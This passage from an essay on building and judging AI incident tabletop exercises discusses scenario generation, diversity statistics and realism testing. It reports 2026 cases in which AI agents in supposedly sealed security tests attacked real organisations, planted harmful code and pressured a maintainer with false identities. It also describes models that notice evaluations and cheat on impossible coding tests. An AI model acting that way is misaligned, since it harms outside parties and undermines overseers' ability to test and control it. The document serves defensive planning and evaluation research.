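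Panda and Reddie also doubt that the models' behaviour reveals much about nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of Payne's games. They suspect that this reflects the published literature on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve far more than backing down. They do see good uses for models in games with human players, such as writing injects, preparing answers to questions that players may ask, and helping the control team judge an unusual move.

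League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, agree with much of this, including that games between models are better evidence about models than about people. But they argue that wargames should study machine behaviour because AI systems will increasingly take part in real decisions. They also question whether the literature explains the escalation. In their own game between two nuclear powers, the models found ways to avoid war, even after one side received new weapons. The models began using nuclear weapons only when the designers gave that side an explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and let the models write their own moves, whereas Payne's models chose from a list, so they can't say which difference mattered.

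They add two warnings for anyone planning to run a model many times. Repetition doesn't remove a bias that every copy of the model shares. A model may also repeat historical events instead of reacting to the game. In their Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier. In an exercise based on a famous breach, a model playing the attacker could likewise follow the real attacker's steps and ignore what the defenders have changed.

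For an AI incident, the strength of Panda and Reddie's objection depends on which role the model plays. Simulated executives can't show whether the company's real executives would hesitate to take a profitable model offline, and using them gives the real executives no practice. But a rogue agent would be a language model in a real incident too, so a model's behavior when defenders cut off its access is direct evidence about at least that model in that set-up. A security team could have several models play the agent, with and without an explicit goal and with no mention of a test, and prepare the exercise around the moves that are hardest to contain.

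## Scenarios limited by what the generator can think of

In the invented weight-theft exercise, a person decided that the incident would be a theft, and the model supplied the contractor, the log entries and the minister's question. The model could have supplied similar details for many other incidents, but a person would have had to choose the incident first. If a company also wants to rehearse incidents that nobody there has thought of, the generator has to come up with them.

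### Schelling's impossibility theorem

In a 1987 essay on war games, which the blog Conversable Economist quotes, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that no amount of rigour or imagination lets a person draw up "a list of the things that would never occur to him". He called this an impossibility theorem. It is true by definition, since anything on the list must have occurred to its author.

Schelling used the theorem to explain what games can do that analysis can't. Games motivate people and let them try out policies they wouldn't yet propose seriously, but he thought these advantages alone didn't show that ordinary analysis couldn't reach the same insights. An analyst working alone can't supply another person's reactions. The player on the other side may distrust an assurance that its author found convincing, or see a threat in a routine message. A game can reveal these reactions even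 if nobody foresaw them.

A tabletop exercise whose events are set in advance gets less of this benefit than a wargame. The players can still surprise each other, but the incident contains only what the writers thought of.

### What a model knows and what it volunteers

Schelling's theorem applies to a language model too, because no model can write a scenario that it has no chance of generating. In practice, that may still leave a very wide range of scenarios. A model is trained on more accident reports, court cases and thrillers than any planner has read, and it can usually describe an unusual kind of incident if somebody names one. But an open request, such as "write an AI incident for us to rehearse", tends to produce the common kinds. *SimpleStrat*, a presentation on making models' answers more varied, describes a model that chose rock 99 times out of 100 in rock paper scissors, although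 its training surely covered paper and scissors. A planner can ask for those moves by name, but not for a kind of incident that the planner has never thought of.

Part of the cause lies in training. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people rate familiar text too highly. They describe a rating as

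*r*(*x*, *y*) = *r*<sub>true</sub>(*x*, *y*) + α log π<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*) + ε

Here *r*<sub>true</sub> is the true usefulness of answer *y* to prompt *x*, π<sub>ref</sub> is the probability of that answer before this stage of training, and ε is noise. The number α measures how strongly the raters prefer typical text. In 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers, α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the model used to measure how typical a text was.

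When several answers are equally useful, training on such ratings raises each one's original probability to the power γ = 1 + α/β and rescales the results to add up to 1, where β is how strongly the training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If, before this training, a model would write about a stolen password 60% of the time, a dishonest employee 30% and a wrongly configured test machine 10%, then with γ = 2 the shares become 78%, 20% and 2%. In 200 scenarios, the planner would see about four on the test machine instead of 20.

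### How alike the answers are

Researchers can compare the meanings of texts by using software to convert each text into a list of numbers and measure how similar the lists are. Identical texts score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests based on those of real users, 50 times each. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

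These figures exaggerate the sameness. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to the same request share a topic, a length and much of their vocabulary even when their ideas differ. They found that pairs with different ideas typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of them passed 0.8. The pairs in the original experiment passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some sameness remained after this correction.

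Schaeffer and colleagues had 15 newer models write 750 metaphors about time. Of these, 80.5% compared time to a river, but many rarer comparisons also appeared, such as a pickpocket and a glacier. If incident scenarios follow the same pattern, a planner who can get past the most common scenario can find unusual ones. It's unclear whether people's metaphors would be more varied, since the river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

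*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 student ideas for cheap products with 200 from GPT-4, a 2023 model. GPT-4's ideas were more alike, with an average similarity of 0.41 to 0.43, compared with 0.22 for the students' ideas. In data from three earlier studies of other creative tasks, the AI ideas were also less varied than the human ones.

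Generating more ideas may not help for long. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), a model wrote 4,000 research ideas on each topic, but only 200 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, and the number of unique ideas levelled off. That count is probably too low. An idea counted as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea scored above 0.8, so late ideas had thousands of chances to be removed, and Schaeffer and colleagues' results suggest that some of the "duplicates" were different ideas. The model is also old now. None of these experiments used crisis scenarios, where facts about a particular company may steer the model away from the ideas it produces most often.

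### Estimating how much is missing

A planner can estimate when a generator is running out of ideas. Suppose a model has written 200 scenarios, a person has sorted them into types of incident, and six types appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next scenario will be a new type is

*P*(new) ≈ *f*<sub>1</sub> / *n* = 6 / 200 = 3%

where *f*<sub>1</sub> is the number of types that appear once and *n* the number of scenarios. To see why, imagine that any one of the 200 had come last. In six cases out of 200, it would have introduced a type that the other 199 lacked.

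The 3% applies to the next scenario from the same model and prompt, not to the next real incident. If a model wrote 200 versions of the stolen password scenario, no type would appear only once, so the estimate would be zero even though all 200 covered the same type of incident. A low estimate therefore means it's time to change the method, even if the set still covers very little.

The second estimate, capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals, and needs two lists. Suppose a model's list has 30 types of incident, a security team's has 24, and 18 appear on both. The model found 18 of the team's 24 types, or 75%. If it also found 75% of all types, its 30 imply a total of 40:

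*N* ≈ (30 × 24) / 18 = 40

Together the lists contain 36 different types, which leaves about four that neither has found.

The overlap between two lists gives a good estimate of the total number of types only if a type on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Two authors who have read about the same famous cases will both list those cases and both miss the obscure ones, so their lists overlap too much and the estimate comes out too low. Suppose that 60 types are possible, but neither author could ever think of 20 of them. The calculation could still give 40, which counts only the types the two authors could think of. Two language models make an especially poor pair because their answers are so alike. A model and a group of engineers should do better, though they may have learned from the same incident reports.

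Both estimates also depend on what counts as one type. Schaeffer and colleagues used three standard computer methods to group the answers to 12 requests for metaphors. One method produced 22 to 41 groups per topic, another 6 to 17, and the third 4 to 23. A planner should define the types in advance and use the estimates mainly to compare generators under the same rules.

### Asking for variety

The easiest change is to ask for many scenarios in one request, because the model's earlier scenarios are then in its context as it writes the next. Terwiesch and colleagues tested this and several other methods. Their variety score is 1 minus the average similarity, so a higher score means more variety. All the rows except those for people and pooled models come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

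| Source of 100 ideas | Variety |
|---|---|
| People | 0.773 |
| Models from four companies, pooled | 0.763 |
| Random personas, such as a nursing student on night shifts | 0.757 |
| A person's problem, with a new solution from the model | 0.739 |
| A random requirement, such as folding flat | 0.735 |
| Short drafts, revised for variety | 0.698 |
| A random Shakespeare sonnet in the prompt | 0.686 |
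| A plain request for 100 ideas | 0.679 |
| Existing ideas, made "bolder" twice | 0.575 |
| One idea in each of 100 separate sessions | 0.452 |

The last row should worry any team that opens a new chat for each exercise. Asking for bolder ideas also backfired, because many of the results shared similar features, particularly scents. A planner who keeps asking for a "more dramatic" incident might get the same blackout each time.

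Personas worked much better than sonnets, perhaps because they were relevant to the task. For AI incidents, a planner could ask what would worry a hospital's network manager, a volunteer who maintains free software, or the night shift at a cloud provider.

Pooling four models did about as well as people, but it added little to the best of them, GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 0.756 alone. The result therefore may not contradict Jiang and colleagues' warning that mixing models may not produce real variety. Pooling mainly protected the researchers from choosing a bad model such as o3-mini, which wasn't in the pool and scored only 0.495 because it kept proposing desk organisers. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), three models wrote metaphors in place of human participants, sometimes in the participants' native languages, but no set of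 their metaphors was as varied as the human one.

*Verbalized Sampling* describes a method of asking a model for several answers with a probability for each. A planner might request ten AI incidents, each with a probability under 5%. In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as a direct request. The probabilities describe how often the model would give each answer and don't predict how often such incidents will happen, so they don't belong in a risk assessment.

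Much of the gain may come from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a request for all possible answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to each of a set of simple questions, the request for all answers covered 93% and the original verbalized-sampling prompt covered 78%. The gap was narrower with a small Llama model, 92% to 89%.

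Rewording a request can also change the style of the answers more than the ideas in them. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to consider which metaphor most models would choose and then do something different. Among the answers they could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise.

A varied set of ideas can still miss a whole region of possibilities. Terwiesch and colleagues measured the distance from each human idea to the nearest of GPT-4o's. Increasing the number of GPT-4o's ideas from 100 to 1,000 cut the average distance from 0.546 to 0.478, with no sign of levelling off. The largest distance fell only from 0.762 to 0.711. Ideas far from GPT-4o's also appealed less to buyers, so missing them may matter less in product development. It still matters in security planning, because an incident that few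 people would think of can do just as much damage.

### Forcing the generator into neglected areas

A grid lets the planner choose the topics instead of leaving them to the model. The planner lists who could be involved and what could fail, then asks the model to write a scenario for every combination. Five actors (an outside thief, an employee, a testing contractor, a customer and the company's own agent) and four failures (wrong access, a missing barrier, monitoring that raises no alert and a mistaken diagnosis) give 20 scenarios. If the model chooses the combinations itself, it will probably choose unevenly. Sakana AI's *String Seed of Thought* reduces this bias by having the model write a random string first and derive its choice from that, but ordinary software can simply go through every combination.

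The best evidence for this approach comes from *SimpleStrat*, which divides the possible answers into groups before asking for any. On questions with several correct answers, it covered up to five times as many of them. *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026) used a grid to write dilemmas for safety training. A model combined 12 domains with three threat models (ways an AI's behaviour could go wrong), then removed unsuitable or repetitive results in a second request, leaving 935 starting scenarios. Training on the dilemmas made the model behave more safely in tests, but the methods that SIGMA beat used the same domains and threat models, so the experiment doesn't show whether the grid helped.

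A grid can't include a row that nobody thought of, and people also remove cells they should have kept. CFG, a European think tank, built a set of public AI scenarios from nine yes-or-no factors, which allow 512 combinations. Its team discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten scenarios. The team left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse to keep the number manageable, although it didn't consider them unlikely. That is sensible for a report to policymakers, but for a set of exercises it's safer to keep a list of the discarded cells and occasionally pick one at random.

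Another approach starts with a defence that has failed. RAND's groups did something similar when they asked what could have prevented a crisis. A company would list everything it relies on, assume that each item stopped working a month ago without anyone noticing, and ask the model what has happened since. The scenarios would then be based on the company's own assumptions instead of the kind of story the model tends to write.

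Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests that should have had no internet connection. According to the report, checking every route to the internet beforehand, or watching the logs live, could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. A planner using this method who listed "our test machines can't reach the internet" and then crossed it out would have come close to describing the real incident. This example only illustrates the method in hindsight, and the method can't help with a defence that nobody knows the company relies on.

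Making a story concrete can also reveal missing steps. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends repeatedly asking "what happens next?" In the group's draft, the United States and China agreed to pause AI development, but the writers noticed that much of the technology for verifying such a pause didn't exist, so they went back and added a programme to develop it. The group also warns that a detailed scenario starts to seem more likely than it is, so one vivid exercise can lead people to neglect other scenarios.

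Schelling's remedy is to use human opponents, but they have blind spots too. In *Wargame players don't know that they don't know*, Downes-Martin (2009) notes that the newer a subject is, the fewer experts it has, and that players often overrate their knowledge of it. In one game, some players claimed world-class expertise in 20 or more new concepts. People also predict their own and others' decisions badly, and tend to assume a foreign opponent thinks as they do. He advises having the opponent do whatever its capabilities allow, regardless of its presumed character. This suits a rogue agent, because nobody knows its character well.

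A company can widen the range of reactions by inviting people who would be affected, such as a software maintainer or a customer's security chief. A model playing the opponent can also surprise the players, but it should be a different model from the one that wrote the scenario, because the same model would overlook the same possibilities in both roles.

### The incidents of 2026

Many people had published AI scenarios by the summer of 2026, when Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed their incidents, so we can roughly test how well those scenarios anticipated what happened.

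After OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found its first three cases. The tests were break-in exercises with invented targets. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the contractor that built the tests had left them connected. One model attacked a real company that shared a name with the invented target. Another put harmful software in a public code library, and 15 real systems installed it. A third broke into an unrelated company and stopped after identifying the target as real. In September, Anthropic added a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of a model broke into outside systems when it could not abort its task.

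An important difference in the UK institute's case was that it had given the model internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts at two security challenges between 25 and 28 July, as quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026). The agents came from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (2026). They tried to get malicious code into a free software project and created false identities to pressure its maintainer. The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no resulting harm.

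| | Typical scenarios published before July 2026 | Incidents disclosed from July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Misuse, rivalry between states, or a model with aims of its own | An agent pursuing its assigned task too far; at Anthropic, also an internet connection left open by mistake |
| Scale | National or worldwide | A small number of organisations |
| Ambiguity | Who is responsible? | Why did the model do it, and did it know the target was real? |
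| Delay in detection | Little or none | Up to three days at the UK institute, and up to about seven months at Anthropic |

The test scenarios and the real cases differ most in cause when it comes to the model's motive. In the scenarios that Anthropic had described on its Alignment Science Blog, models acted against a user's instructions for reasons of their own, such as protecting another model. In the real cases, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task. The models ignored or misread signs that their targets were real, and kept going. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports the UK institute's similar conclusion that agents in research settings can cause harm without deliberate misuse.

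The published scenarios were far too large in scale. The most serious effect Anthropic identified in July was access to several hundred rows of a company's data. By contrast, CFG counted misuse as large-scale only above thresholds such as a million deaths. In AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's best-known scenario, an AI system speeds up research 50-fold while its developer wonders whether it can be trusted. RAND's Robot Insurgency is a national emergency from the start.

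The ambiguity also differed from that in RAND's exercise, where players had to ask who was attacking. Anthropic knew which models were responsible as soon as it found the records, but it changed its mind about why the incidents had happened. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models had said they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased and their behaviour reckless, and that it shouldn't have relied so heavily on what they said they believed. One model's reasoning would have led some of Anthropic's newer monitoring software to report that no real harm was occurring. A good inject could give players a similarly reassuring report.

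The delay is the easiest difference to build into an exercise. Anthropic found the first three cases on 24 July, though the earliest had taken place in April. The first search missed the January case, so it came to light only in August. None of the three organisations in the July report had noticed the intrusions. The code library's security software removed the harmful package after about an hour, but Anthropic learned what its model had done only from its own review. Cyber Daily's *Oh no, not again* (2026) reports that the UK institute began investigating within an hour of noticing the activity. An exercise on the Anthropic cases would have to open with months-old records and victims who are unaware of the intrusions.

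This comparison is somewhat unfair to the earlier authors, because CFG and the AI Futures Project wanted to inform policy on much larger dangers, not predict the next incident. Companies may also have rehearsed something closer in private. Some elements of the incident had already appeared in print. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) cites earlier documents that named manipulation of people as a danger, including Anthropic's own risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. One of the paper's five scenarios has an AI persuade an engineer to accept flawed code, but this doesn't count as foresight because the paper was finished after the UK incident.

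Anthropic's testing is a fairer comparison because it was meant to find dangerous behaviour before release. Anthropic admits that this testing "did not anticipate" the incidents. The tests had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within the permitted targets. The possibility became apparent when agents did something unexpected on a live network. Schelling wanted this kind of surprise from an opponent, but no exercise should attack real companies to get it.

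### Testing a model that hasn't read the news

Would a language model have done better than the human authors? Asking a current model is useless, since it may have read about the incidents. A fair test needs an older model and some precautions:

1. **Choose a model released before 21 July 2026**, when OpenAI disclosed the incident that started the series. Developers' stated training cut-offs can be vague, but a model can't have learned from reports that appeared after its release. A downloaded copy is best, because a company can update a model that it runs online.
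2. **Shut out later information.** The model should have no web search, and its grounding documents must be copies saved before that date. An old publication date isn't enough, because authors revise pages. Anthropic's report of 30 July, for example, contains a correction from 3 August.
3. **Use a prompt written before the events**, or by someone who doesn't know about them. A person who knows what happened could easily ask for "incidents during testing" and give away half the answer.
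4. **Generate the same number of scenarios with each method**, for example 200 from a plain request, 200 from a grid and 200 from a list of failed defences.
5. **Fix the scoring rule before reading the results**, and have judges apply it without knowing which method produced which scenario.

For the Anthropic cases, the rule could list four features: the agent is pursuing its assigned task, the company wrongly believes the test is sealed off, the victim is an outsider, and nobody notices for weeks. A scenario in which a thief steals weights through a test server has none. One in which an agent leaves a supposedly sealed test and attacks a customer, setting off an alarm at once, has the first three. Judges have to decide in advance whether three is enough, because if they are free to choose which features matter afterward, they could say that almost any scenario predicted the incidents.

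The judges should also score some invented incidents that are as detailed as the real ones. If the 200 scenarios match four out of five incidents in both groups, the matching rule is probably too loose to measure foresight.

Even a careful test would give weak evidence for now. All four Anthropic cases came from tests built by the same contractor, with the same kind of mistake, so they are closer to one event than to four. With the UK and OpenAI cases, that makes about three separate events, and a method that anticipates two of them could easily just be luckier than one that anticipates only one. The test also has no human control group, because security engineers already read about the cases in July.

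A company can solve both problems by testing predictions against future incidents. Its engineers and several current models would each write a list of possible incidents now, and the company would seal the lists. A year later, judges would compare them with the incidents that had happened since. Neither the engineers nor the models could have known about those incidents when they wrote their lists.

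## How to tell whether an exercise is realistic

Someone has to judge whether a script is realistic before the exercise, without waiting to see whether real incidents resemble it. A script can be realistic because its technical facts are correct or because each event follows sensibly from the ones before. It can also give players the decisions and gaps in information that real responders would face, or put them under the same pressure. A script can have any one of these qualities without the others.

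Suppose the incident lead receives this invented message at 10:10:

> "At 02:13 our code-repair agent logged in to another firm's server with a password from an old file. It changed three firewall settings, then deleted its own log entries so that nobody would switch it off."

Nothing in it is technically impossible, and the events make sense in that order, but nobody could know by 10:10 why the agent deleted the entries. The message reveals the cause, as the word "thief" does in the weight-theft draft, so the players no longer have to decide under uncertainty whether to withdraw the model everywhere or only from one customer.

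The planner can replace the last sentence with "There is a nine-minute gap in its log after that." The players then have to act without knowing the cause. The exercise still lacks realistic pressure if they get 40 quiet minutes to discuss the message, because in a real incident the other firm, the customer and the chief executive would all be phoning.

Tabletop exercises usually avoid putting participants under pressure on purpose. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) describes them as typically calm, with time compressed so that a group can cover more material. This format suits a company that only wants to check its plan.

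### Problems that exist only in the game

*Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) catalogues the ways military wargames go wrong. Its seven contributors came from the US Naval War College and CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy. They call a game valid to the extent that players work on real problems rather than artificial ones the game creates.

Missing information can be either kind of problem. Robert Rubel, one of the seven, describes umpires who tell a commander how many forces he has lost but not why, because they have no time to work it out. The commander has to guess, which looks like the "fog of war" but teaches nothing about war. An AI exercise has the same fault if the incident lead asks which accounts opened the model store and control has no answer, since a real engineer could look that up in two minutes. But if the cloud provider has lost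 the logs, the gap belongs in the exercise.

The list also includes too much information, since very specific details can steer players towards an action they might not otherwise consider. The message about the agent's motive does this.

Players also learn to use cues from the game that a real incident wouldn't give them. Weuve and colleagues describe a naval officer who kept his radars off in a computer wargame until the software switched from two-minute to 30-second turns, because the switch meant that missiles were on their way. Players in a tabletop exercise with six injects have a similar advantage because they know that all six matter, whereas a real security duty officer spends most of the day on alerts that turn out not to matter.

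Jumps in time make an exercise less realistic in a way that is harder to notice. Professional games have to finish on schedule, so the director often skips ahead, and the umpires have to assume what the players would have decided in between. Rubel argues that the game then becomes a story told by the umpires. Any one-day exercise that includes the EU's final incident report runs this risk, because it has to skip the weeks before the report. Before each jump, control can ask the players what they would do in the skipped weeks and record their answers.

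Other faults come from hidden assumptions. Rubel's team once used a simulation in which American tactical aircraft were only 25% effective at night, because a programmer had written that rule before night-vision equipment arrived and nobody had removed it. The rule was found because air commanders complained about strange results. An AI exercise could contain a similar rule, for example that an agent stops as soon as someone revokes its password.

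The catalogue comes from experience, and Weuve and colleagues say their approach isn't strictly scientific. The catalogue doesn't show how often each fault occurs, but it is still a good checklist because a planner can look for most of the faults in a draft.

### Asking experts for a score

The simplest way to measure realism is to have experts rate the script. Questionnaires and rating scales are among the most common tools in the disaster exercises that Mahdi and colleagues reviewed. They are cheap, but two experts who find a script equally realistic may score it 7 and 4 unless the scale describes what each score means.

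*A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) includes a realism scale for simulated tests of AI models. A scenario earns 10 if it has plausible names, contact details and a coherent backstory, with no obvious sign of a test. Scores from 7 to 9 allow small oddities, such as slightly generic names, and a cartoonish or contradictory scenario gets 1. The judge must also mark down "suspiciously convenient information", which would apply to the message about the agent's motive. Because the scale gives only one score, a scenario with perfect names and an absurd decision could end up in the middle.

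*SchemeArena* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI agents, scores feasibility (could this happen with these tools and roles?) separately from plausibility (would a real organisation work like this?). Giving an agent permission to delete its company's only copy of a model, for example, is feasible but not very plausible. A language model rated 200 of the scenarios from 1 to 4 on 14 criteria that make this distinction, and gave a separate yes or no for internal consistency.

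The scenarios averaged 3.21. That is hard to judge without scores for real events on the same scale, and real events can score surprisingly low. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated records of AI use from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real), and it sometimes confidently labelled genuine records as tests. A planner who uses a rating scale should therefore slip a few real incidents in among the scenarios and compare their scores.

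### When raters agree and are wrong

Researchers often report how closely raters agree, and a common measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It compares how much the scenarios' scores differ from each other with how much the raters differ over the same scenario. In its simplest form,

ICC = (*B* − *W*) / (*B* + (*k* − 1)*W*)

where *k* is the number of raters, *B* is the variance of the scenarios' average scores multiplied by *k*, and *W* is the average variance among the raters' scores for one scenario. A value of 1 means perfect agreement.

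Suppose two security experts rate four invented scenarios for realism from 1 to 10. In each, a company's AI agent breaks into another firm. The scenarios differ only in how the company finds out.

| How the company finds out | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| An alarm within minutes | 9 | 9 |
| A routine check that evening | 7 | 8 |
| A customer's complaint a week later | 4 | 3 |
| A search of old records months later | 2 | 2 |

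Here *B* is 21.67 and *W* is 0.25, so the ICC is 21.42 / 21.92, or about 0.98. Few real panels agree this well. But both experts gave a 2 to the scenario closest to Anthropic's discovery of its models' intrusions in 2026. They agreed because they had both learned from incidents in which an alarm goes off.

The ICC can also be low when raters hardly differ. If both experts give every scenario an 8 or a 9, but never the same score for the same scenario, every average is 8.5, *B* is zero and the ICC falls to −1. The experts are only a point apart on each scenario, but their scores can't be used to distinguish the scenarios. It helps to report the raw differences too, and to name the version of the ICC, because a rater who is always two points stricter lowers the ICC in some versions but not in others.

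Training can make raters more consistent. *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies of exercises in sorting casualties by urgency, in which facilitators practised scoring beforehand and used reference sheets and fixed scripts. Those raters could compare each answer with a reference standard, but there is none for the realism of an AI incident, so training there may just teach everyone the trainer's assumptions. A panel with a security engineer, a lawyer and someone who has lived through an AI incident will probably agree less than raters trained together, but its disagreements will be more useful.

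### Guessing the author and comparing with real records

A blind guessing test measures style rather than realism, although it seems more objective than a score. Judges read scripts without the writers' names and say whether a person or a model wrote each one. If they are right only half the time on an even mix, they can't tell the difference. But a person can write a poor scenario, and judges might recognise a model's script by its tidy phrasing even if every fact and decision in it is right.

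Comparing the script with records of real events is more informative. Most recent work on this comes from testing AI models. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool in which one model, the auditor, invents a situation and plays the people and software in it while the model under test responds. Another model then scores the record of the conversation. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The tests need to look real because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Exercise planners can borrow the methods of comparison, but they don't need to fool anyone, because human players always know they are in an exercise.

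Kissane and colleagues gave a judge pairs of records, one from a Petri test and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. The "realism win rate" is

*R* = pairs in which the judge picks the simulated record / all pairs

The win rate is how often the judge mistakes the simulated record for the real one, so 50% means it can't tell them apart. The simulated tasks asked a model to fix faulty code without changing the tests, one of which was impossible to pass honestly. The win rate was 4.6% when the auditor had to invent everything, and rose to 32.8% when it had real instructions, tool descriptions and code to build on. This is good evidence for grounding simulations in real material, though the judge still picked out the real record about two times in three.

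With real materials, the judge flagged simulations as "too clean" much less often, but flagged inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor had more details to keep consistent. A company that gives a model its full network records could likewise get an exercise with more realistic details but more contradictions between them.

Individual messages can also improve without making the whole exercise more believable. In *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little*, a post from the same fellowship programme at Anthropic, the auditor used a model that imitates how real people write to chatbots. The win rate of its opening messages rose from 23% to 47%, making them close to indistinguishable from real ones, but the win rate of whole conversations didn't rise. The judge's criticisms were now about the subject matter, which was often harmful or distressing,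 and a "clean narrative arc".

When the judge mistook a real conversation for a test, it often cited the harmful subject but rarely a tidy story. A tidy story therefore seems to be a fair sign that a conversation is fake, but a dramatic subject is not. Exercise scripts are very prone to tidy stories, in which each message raises the stakes and the last one brings in the minister. To avoid this, a planner could add a false alarm, a colleague who answers the wrong question, or an hour in which nothing new arrives.

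### What a paired comparison needs

The real records have to be about a similar subject to the exercise. Kissane and colleagues compared real conversations with each other and found that harmful ones usually seemed less realistic than ordinary ones, although all were genuine. They also tested a scenario in which a model could prevent its own shutdown. The scenario's win rate was near zero even with real materials, 15.0% after they rewrote the scenario, and 19.3% with both changes. Records of other emergencies make a fairer comparison for an exercise about stolen weights, because the theft will look fake next to records of routine security work, whatever the planner does.

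An exercise and the real incident it is compared with need to be in the same form. A published incident report is a bad match, because its writers already knew how the incident ended. The original alerts, chat messages and call notes are better, but usually only the affected company has them. There are few AI incidents to choose from, and judges may recognise the famous ones, so a company may have to use its own near misses and ordinary break-ins.

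*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a test that requires fewer assumptions. A simulator continues a real session, and a judge compares both the original and the continuation with 30 other real sessions. Ten of those contain misbehaviour, so that misbehaviour alone doesn't identify a session as a test. The main measure is the gap between the original's and the continuation's win rates, which shows how much realism the simulator has lost. A planner could take the first hour of a past incident, have a model write the second hour, and run the same comparison.

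A 50% result is weaker evidence of realism when it comes from few comparisons. If judges choose the script in 10 of 20 independent pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 70%. A judge who isn't paying attention will also score about 50%, so it's worth including some deliberately bad scripts to confirm that the judges can spot them.

### Models as judges

Expert time is expensive, so a language model can compare hundreds of pairs of scripts instead. However, the choice of model can change which script is judged more realistic. In Kissane and colleagues' work, Sonnet 4.5 was more likely than Gemini 3 Pro to judge harmful conversations unrealistic.

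A weak judge can even prefer a simulated record to a real one. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the simulated record in 66% of pairs before any attempt to improve it, and in 83% afterwards. Other models picked simulated records far less often. A win rate well above 50% for simulated records means that the judge has a mistaken picture of what real records look like.

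Ahlqvist and colleagues improve a simulation by having the auditor write four versions of each step. A copy of the model under test criticises each version twice, then picks the most lifelike in a small knockout tournament. This raised the win rate from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5.

A copy of the same model also made the final comparisons, so part of the gain may be skill at producing what that model rates as realistic. That can't explain all of it, because different judges found that the models under test also voiced suspicion less often. The researchers checked their measure of voiced suspicion against 65 records they had labelled by hand, but nobody checked the realism judgements against human ones. A planner could do that by having experts judge 20 or 30 of the pairs before a model judges the rest, and that model shouldn't be the one that wrote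 the script.

The remaining gap is large even for dull subjects. When Ahlqvist and colleagues had simulators re-create 50 real coding tasks, the best single method won under 20% of comparisons with the real records for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Since the task was the same in both records, the judge must have told them apart by the surroundings or the way the work unfolded.

### Watching the players

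Players' behaviour is the only direct evidence of the pressure they are under. An observer can time each decision, count how often players step out of their roles (for example, by asking "would control let us do that?"), and note whether they call the people they would really call. If a message looks fake, players may start talking about the exercise instead of the incident.

These signs are ambiguous. A calm team may be skilled or bored, and a question to control may be reasonable. Weuve and colleagues warn that players also change their behaviour when important people are watching, so a visiting regulator could make a team more cautious than it would be in a real incident. The observer needs to ask the players promptly why they acted as they did. One of the contributors, Stephen Downes-Martin, reckons that 90% of a game's data is in the players' heads and lost unless somebody records it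 immediately.

More realism doesn't always change behaviour. Sonnet 4.5 cheated on the impossible coding tests about as often when the simulation looked real as when it looked fake. If people are similar, a planner's time is better spent on details that affect a choice, such as who can switch off an account, than on getting the logo on an email right.

### Why a realistic exercise can be useless

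An exercise could closely match real records and still test nothing. For example, it might perfectly reproduce a typical morning at an AI company, with no crisis and an odd alert that turns out to be a backup job. Weuve and colleagues call a game "healthy" if it meets its objectives, which is a different standard from realism.

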